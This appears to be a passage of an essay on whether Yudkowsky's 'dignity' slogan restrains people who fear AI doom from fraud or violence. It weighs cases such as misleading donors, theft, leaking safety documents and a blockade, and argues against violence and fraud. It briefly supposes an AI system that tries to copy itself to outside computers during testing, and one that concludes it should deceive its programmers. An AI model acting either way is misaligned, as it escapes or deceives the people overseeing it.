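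Others hear a call to a heroic last stand, which is more dangerous. Readers of the two posts suggested "die with honor" and "with a shield or on it", which Spartan mothers supposedly told their sons. One quoted a samurai's advice to fight as if already dead. Yudkowsky's scoring may encourage this a little, since he tells readers that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point will personally die with a hundred. A young man who expects to die within a few years could conclude that a spectacular sacrifice would be the most dignified way to die. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, trying to explain the attack on Altman's home, suggested that an attacker might want to show how strongly he believed.

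The post answers this. Yudkowsky says that running through the streets wailing about doom is undignified because it makes people associate the belief with those who can't control themselves, and the same reason applies far more strongly to a firebomb. He also measures a person's dignity by how much they improve humanity's odds, not by how much they suffer for it. But slogans spread further than their explanations, and someone who has seen only the phrase "death with dignity strategy" has none of these answers.

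Many people find it easier to persist when they think of themselves as fighting, and martial language isn't always dangerous. A doctor can "fight" an epidemic for years without hurting anyone. The risk comes from combining the language of a last stand with the belief that one will die soon and that nothing lawful can help.

### Four test cases

Yudkowsky's two senses of dignity agree in easy cases. Harder ones show how much depends on facts that the person deciding may not have.

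Suppose the staff of a charity think humanity has a 5% chance of survival, but tell donors the odds are about even because people prefer to give to causes that can win. The extra money adds 0.001 bits to humanity's log odds, while exposure would subtract 0.05 bits because officials would stop trusting other people who warn about AI. The lie is then worth telling only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%. A lie that a whole office knows about and has put in writing is unlikely to be that safe. These figures are invented, but Yudkowsky's answer is surely right in this case.

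Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people had urged him to lie about the arrival of superhuman AI to win supporters. He noticed that they never mentioned how hard it is to protect a lie from every later question.

A subtler shortcut is to mislead people without lying. The five MIRI researchers who answered Bensinger's survey put the risk at 66% to 98%. If a charity with that spread of views quoted only the 66% to its donors, it would mislead them. A rule against lying might not forbid this, but asking whether it is a dignified way to treat a supporter would probably rule it out, so the ordinary sense of "dignity" is useful where a narrow rule has a gap.

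A typical bank robbery yields a few thousand dollars and often ends in arrest, so it is a bad plan by almost any standard. But if a large, untraceable theft paid for good research, it might slightly raise humanity's chance of survival, and it would then count as dignified in the technical sense. It would not be dignified in the ordinary sense, and the people who lost the money would object to it.

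The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a warning that seemingly safe thefts can backfire. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and his foundation funded work on AI risk. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud for taking billions of dollars of customers' money. His motives are disputed, and he may not have taken the money for any cause. After the collapse, the grants stopped, some recipients faced demands to repay them, and the movement's reputation suffered badly. Taking the money would have been wrong even if the foundation had gone on making grants.

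Suppose an engineer finds that her company's new system tried to copy itself to outside computers during a test, although the company has told the public that testing found nothing alarming. She reports it, and her managers decide to carry on. Yudkowsky describes almost this situation in his post and says it is more dignified for humanity to die after someone has warned the managers. He doesn't discuss what that person should do next, such as whether to leak the safety documents.

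Publishing the documents might bring in a regulator and raise the odds of survival. But it might lower the odds if the documents contain technical details that help a rival, or if other companies stop writing down bad results in response. Telling the truth and keeping one's word are both dignified in the ordinary sense, and she has signed a confidentiality agreement.

In 2008 Yudkowsky defended absolute secrecy in a case that seems even worse. He wrote that a priest should not report a murderer who confesses that he plans to kill again, because without the promise of secrecy the murderer would never have come and the priest could not have tried to dissuade him. Likewise, a company that expects its tests to leak may run fewer of them. But the comparison is weak in one important way, because the murderer chooses to confess, while a company has to test its products for legal or commercial reasons,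 and other people bear the risk.

She can avoid much of the conflict by complaining first to the board, then to a regulator, and, if neither acts, publishing only the test result. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Whether she should go further depends on how clear the evidence is, and she should ask somebody outside the company to check it.

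**A peaceful illegal blockade.** Thirty people sit in front of a data centre's gates for a morning and wait for the police to arrest them. They don't lie or hide their identities. The blockade won't meaningfully delay AI, so its value depends on how it affects public support for a law on AI. The evidence on peaceful protest is fairly encouraging, but people dislike being kept from work. A blockade could also hurt someone if it held up an ambulance.

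The blockade is dignified in Yudkowsky's technical sense if the publicity helps, but in the ordinary sense people will disagree about whether it is courageous or a nuisance. The protesters learn nothing new from the standard. Still, they are acting openly, which is a good reason to treat the blockade differently from the two frauds, because if they have misjudged the public's reaction, they will soon find out and can stop.

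### Other ways to restrain people

Three alternatives to dignity as a restraint are fixed moral rules, playing to your outs, and obeying the law. The table shows how each would apply to the four cases.

| Case | Dignity, as survival odds | Fixed rules | Playing to your outs | Obeying the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading donors | No, if exposure is likely | No | No, if it is a bad plan | No, if it amounts to fraud |
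| Robbing a bank | No, unless it is large and safe | No | No, if it is a bad plan | No |
| Leaking safety documents | Depends on what they contain | Honesty and promises conflict | Yes, if it could change the outcome | Often no, with some protected exceptions |
| Peaceful illegal blockade | Depends on public reaction | Usually yes | Yes, if it could change the outcome | No |

The Alignment Forum's reference entry *ethical injunction* defines the term as a rule not to do something even when it is the right thing to do. Such a rule makes sense because a person who concludes that an act is right may be mistaken. Yudkowsky first illustrated the idea with an unfinished AI system whose programmers may have given it the wrong goals. If the system concludes that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is a fault in its goals, so it should shut down without reconsidering. A person who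 concludes that they should murder an innocent friend has the same reason to distrust the conclusion.

Suppose a person decides on 100 occasions that a fraud would do more good than harm, and is right ten times. If a good fraud gains as much as a bad one loses, a rule against all fraud gives up ten gains and avoids ninety losses. The rule would do more harm than good if each gain were more than nine times as large as each loss, and someone who expects a fraud to save 8 billion lives will claim that the gain is far larger than that. But a fraud that backfires can also destroy humanity's chance of survival, so the losses are on the same scale.

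Unlike the argument from the consequences of failure, this reasoning works as well at 50% as at 1%, because it depends on how often people misjudge. It also explains why the rules need to hold under pressure. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Fichte, who said he wouldn't break his word even to save humanity, and defends him against critics who thought this was vanity. If people know that someone will lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they can't believe that person then. In 2008 Yudkowsky held that ethics that gave way at that point were no ethics at all. In 2022 he was much less firm, suggesting there might be an argument for breaking the rules if doing so would really save the world.

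A reader of the 2008 essay objected that ethics that wouldn't have him save the world aren't worth having. The objection has some force, since any rule strict enough to be trusted will sometimes forbid the one act that would have worked. Yudkowsky didn't call his rules absolute, because he didn't trust the universe to be kind enough for that, and he thought it was a dodge to reply that no human could ever know that killing one person would save five. So his rules allow exceptions too, but only in much more extreme cases than a calculation would.

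Rules against lying, theft and killing also give little guidance in new situations, and two rules can conflict, as they do for the engineer. People can relabel their actions too, calling a lie "messaging". Yudkowsky observed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always end up arguing for less strictness. A useful check, then, is whether someone's clever reasoning only ever loosens the rules, which is a reason to distrust it.

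*Terrorism is bad actually*, an essay on violence over AI, also puts the moral rule first. It then adds that civilisation depends on settling conflicts with words, and that terrorism is ineffective largely because people punish it to protect that principle. This order is better than Yudkowsky's in 2026, when he mainly told readers that violence would not work. If violence fails partly because most people refuse to reward it, then its failure depends on their moral objection, and violence might work well in a society that gave up that objection.

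Ladish wrote that his slogan, "playing to your outs", didn't license bad plans, but that warning excludes only plans that the person already recognises as bad. In the discussion below his post, he agreed that dying with dignity is the better frame for discouraging unethical behaviour. He was frustrated at having to add the warning, and compared it to ending an article on standing up to bullies with a reminder not to murder them. He also thought that the shortage of people producing good plans mattered more than the risk of dangerous ones.

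One reader replied that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would do a lot of random things that got in each other's way. Another advised people not to get too clever. Someone who has devised a campaign of psychological warfare against OpenAI should expect it to backfire, and would do better to promote research, persuade friends and volunteer. This advice is probably safer than either slogan, though less inspiring.

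People can use both ideas. Another commenter had needed a period of mourning to accept how bad things looked, but didn't want that mood while working from hour to hour. Such a person may do better to think about outs during ordinary work and about dignity when a colleague suggests something dishonest.

**Obeying the law** doesn't require anyone to estimate p(doom), and laws are public. Someone tempted to rob a bank doesn't have to judge their own skill at forecasting consequences. But the law permits many unethical acts, including most lies to the public about how likely doom is. It also forbids some acts that many people now admire, such as the sit-ins of the American civil rights movement. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gave the older example of England's civil war, in which Parliament used force against King Charles I and claimed to be defending established rules that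 the king was breaking.

Legal penalties also deter people less if they expect to die soon. Someone facing a 20-year sentence who puts the risk of doom at 10% every ten years can expect to serve about 18 years. Someone who puts it at 70% every three years can expect to serve about two and a half before the world ends. The second person may still fear arrest, disgrace and losing their remaining time with their family, but the length of the sentence hardly matters to them.

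### Does any of this change what people do?

The evidence for dignity in Yudkowsky's post is his own conduct. He expected to behave well, and he has argued in public for treaties and against violence. However, he held strong views about honesty long before 2022, so his behaviour can't show what the slogan adds. Readers do at least use the post as a restraint. During an online discussion of his *TIME* article, one person defended enforcing a treaty and sent others to the questions and answers in the 2022 post, so that nobody would take it as permission for drastic schemes of their own. Another, applying the same principle, thought a call for airstrikes was exactly the kind of conclusion that people should distrust.

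Nearly everyone who fears AI doom is peaceful, but so is nearly everyone else, which makes this weak evidence that any particular restraint works. FTX is weak evidence against fixed rules. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* had been online for 14 years when FTX collapsed, but it hadn't prevented the fraud. Within days, posts on the Effective Altruism Forum condemning the fraud linked to it. Nobody can count the frauds it did prevent, because people who decide against a crime seldom say so.

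Research on ordinary cheating suggests that reminders alone do little. In a 2008 experiment, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked people to recall the Ten Commandments before a test on which they could cheat for money, and reported that this stopped the cheating. When Bruno Verschuere and colleagues combined 19 replications with a total of 4,674 participants in 2018, they found no such effect. If recalling the Ten Commandments doesn't make students more honest on a test, a slogan from a blog post probably won't reliably stop somebody who believes the world is at stake from taking unethical shortcuts.

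Social surroundings may matter more. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and reported in 1993 that students cheated less at colleges with honour codes. Fellow students' behaviour predicted cheating even better than honour codes did. These are correlations, and honest students may prefer colleges with codes. As for legal penalties, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. That is somewhat reassuring, because a long prison sentence would mean little to someone who expects doom within three years.

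If these findings carry over, a person who fears their own desperation should rely more on telling honest friends what they are considering than on choosing the right motto. An organisation can similarly have outsiders check its accounts and public claims. Both practices make misconduct more likely to be discovered, and neither requires anyone to judge correctly, under pressure, whether their case is an exception.
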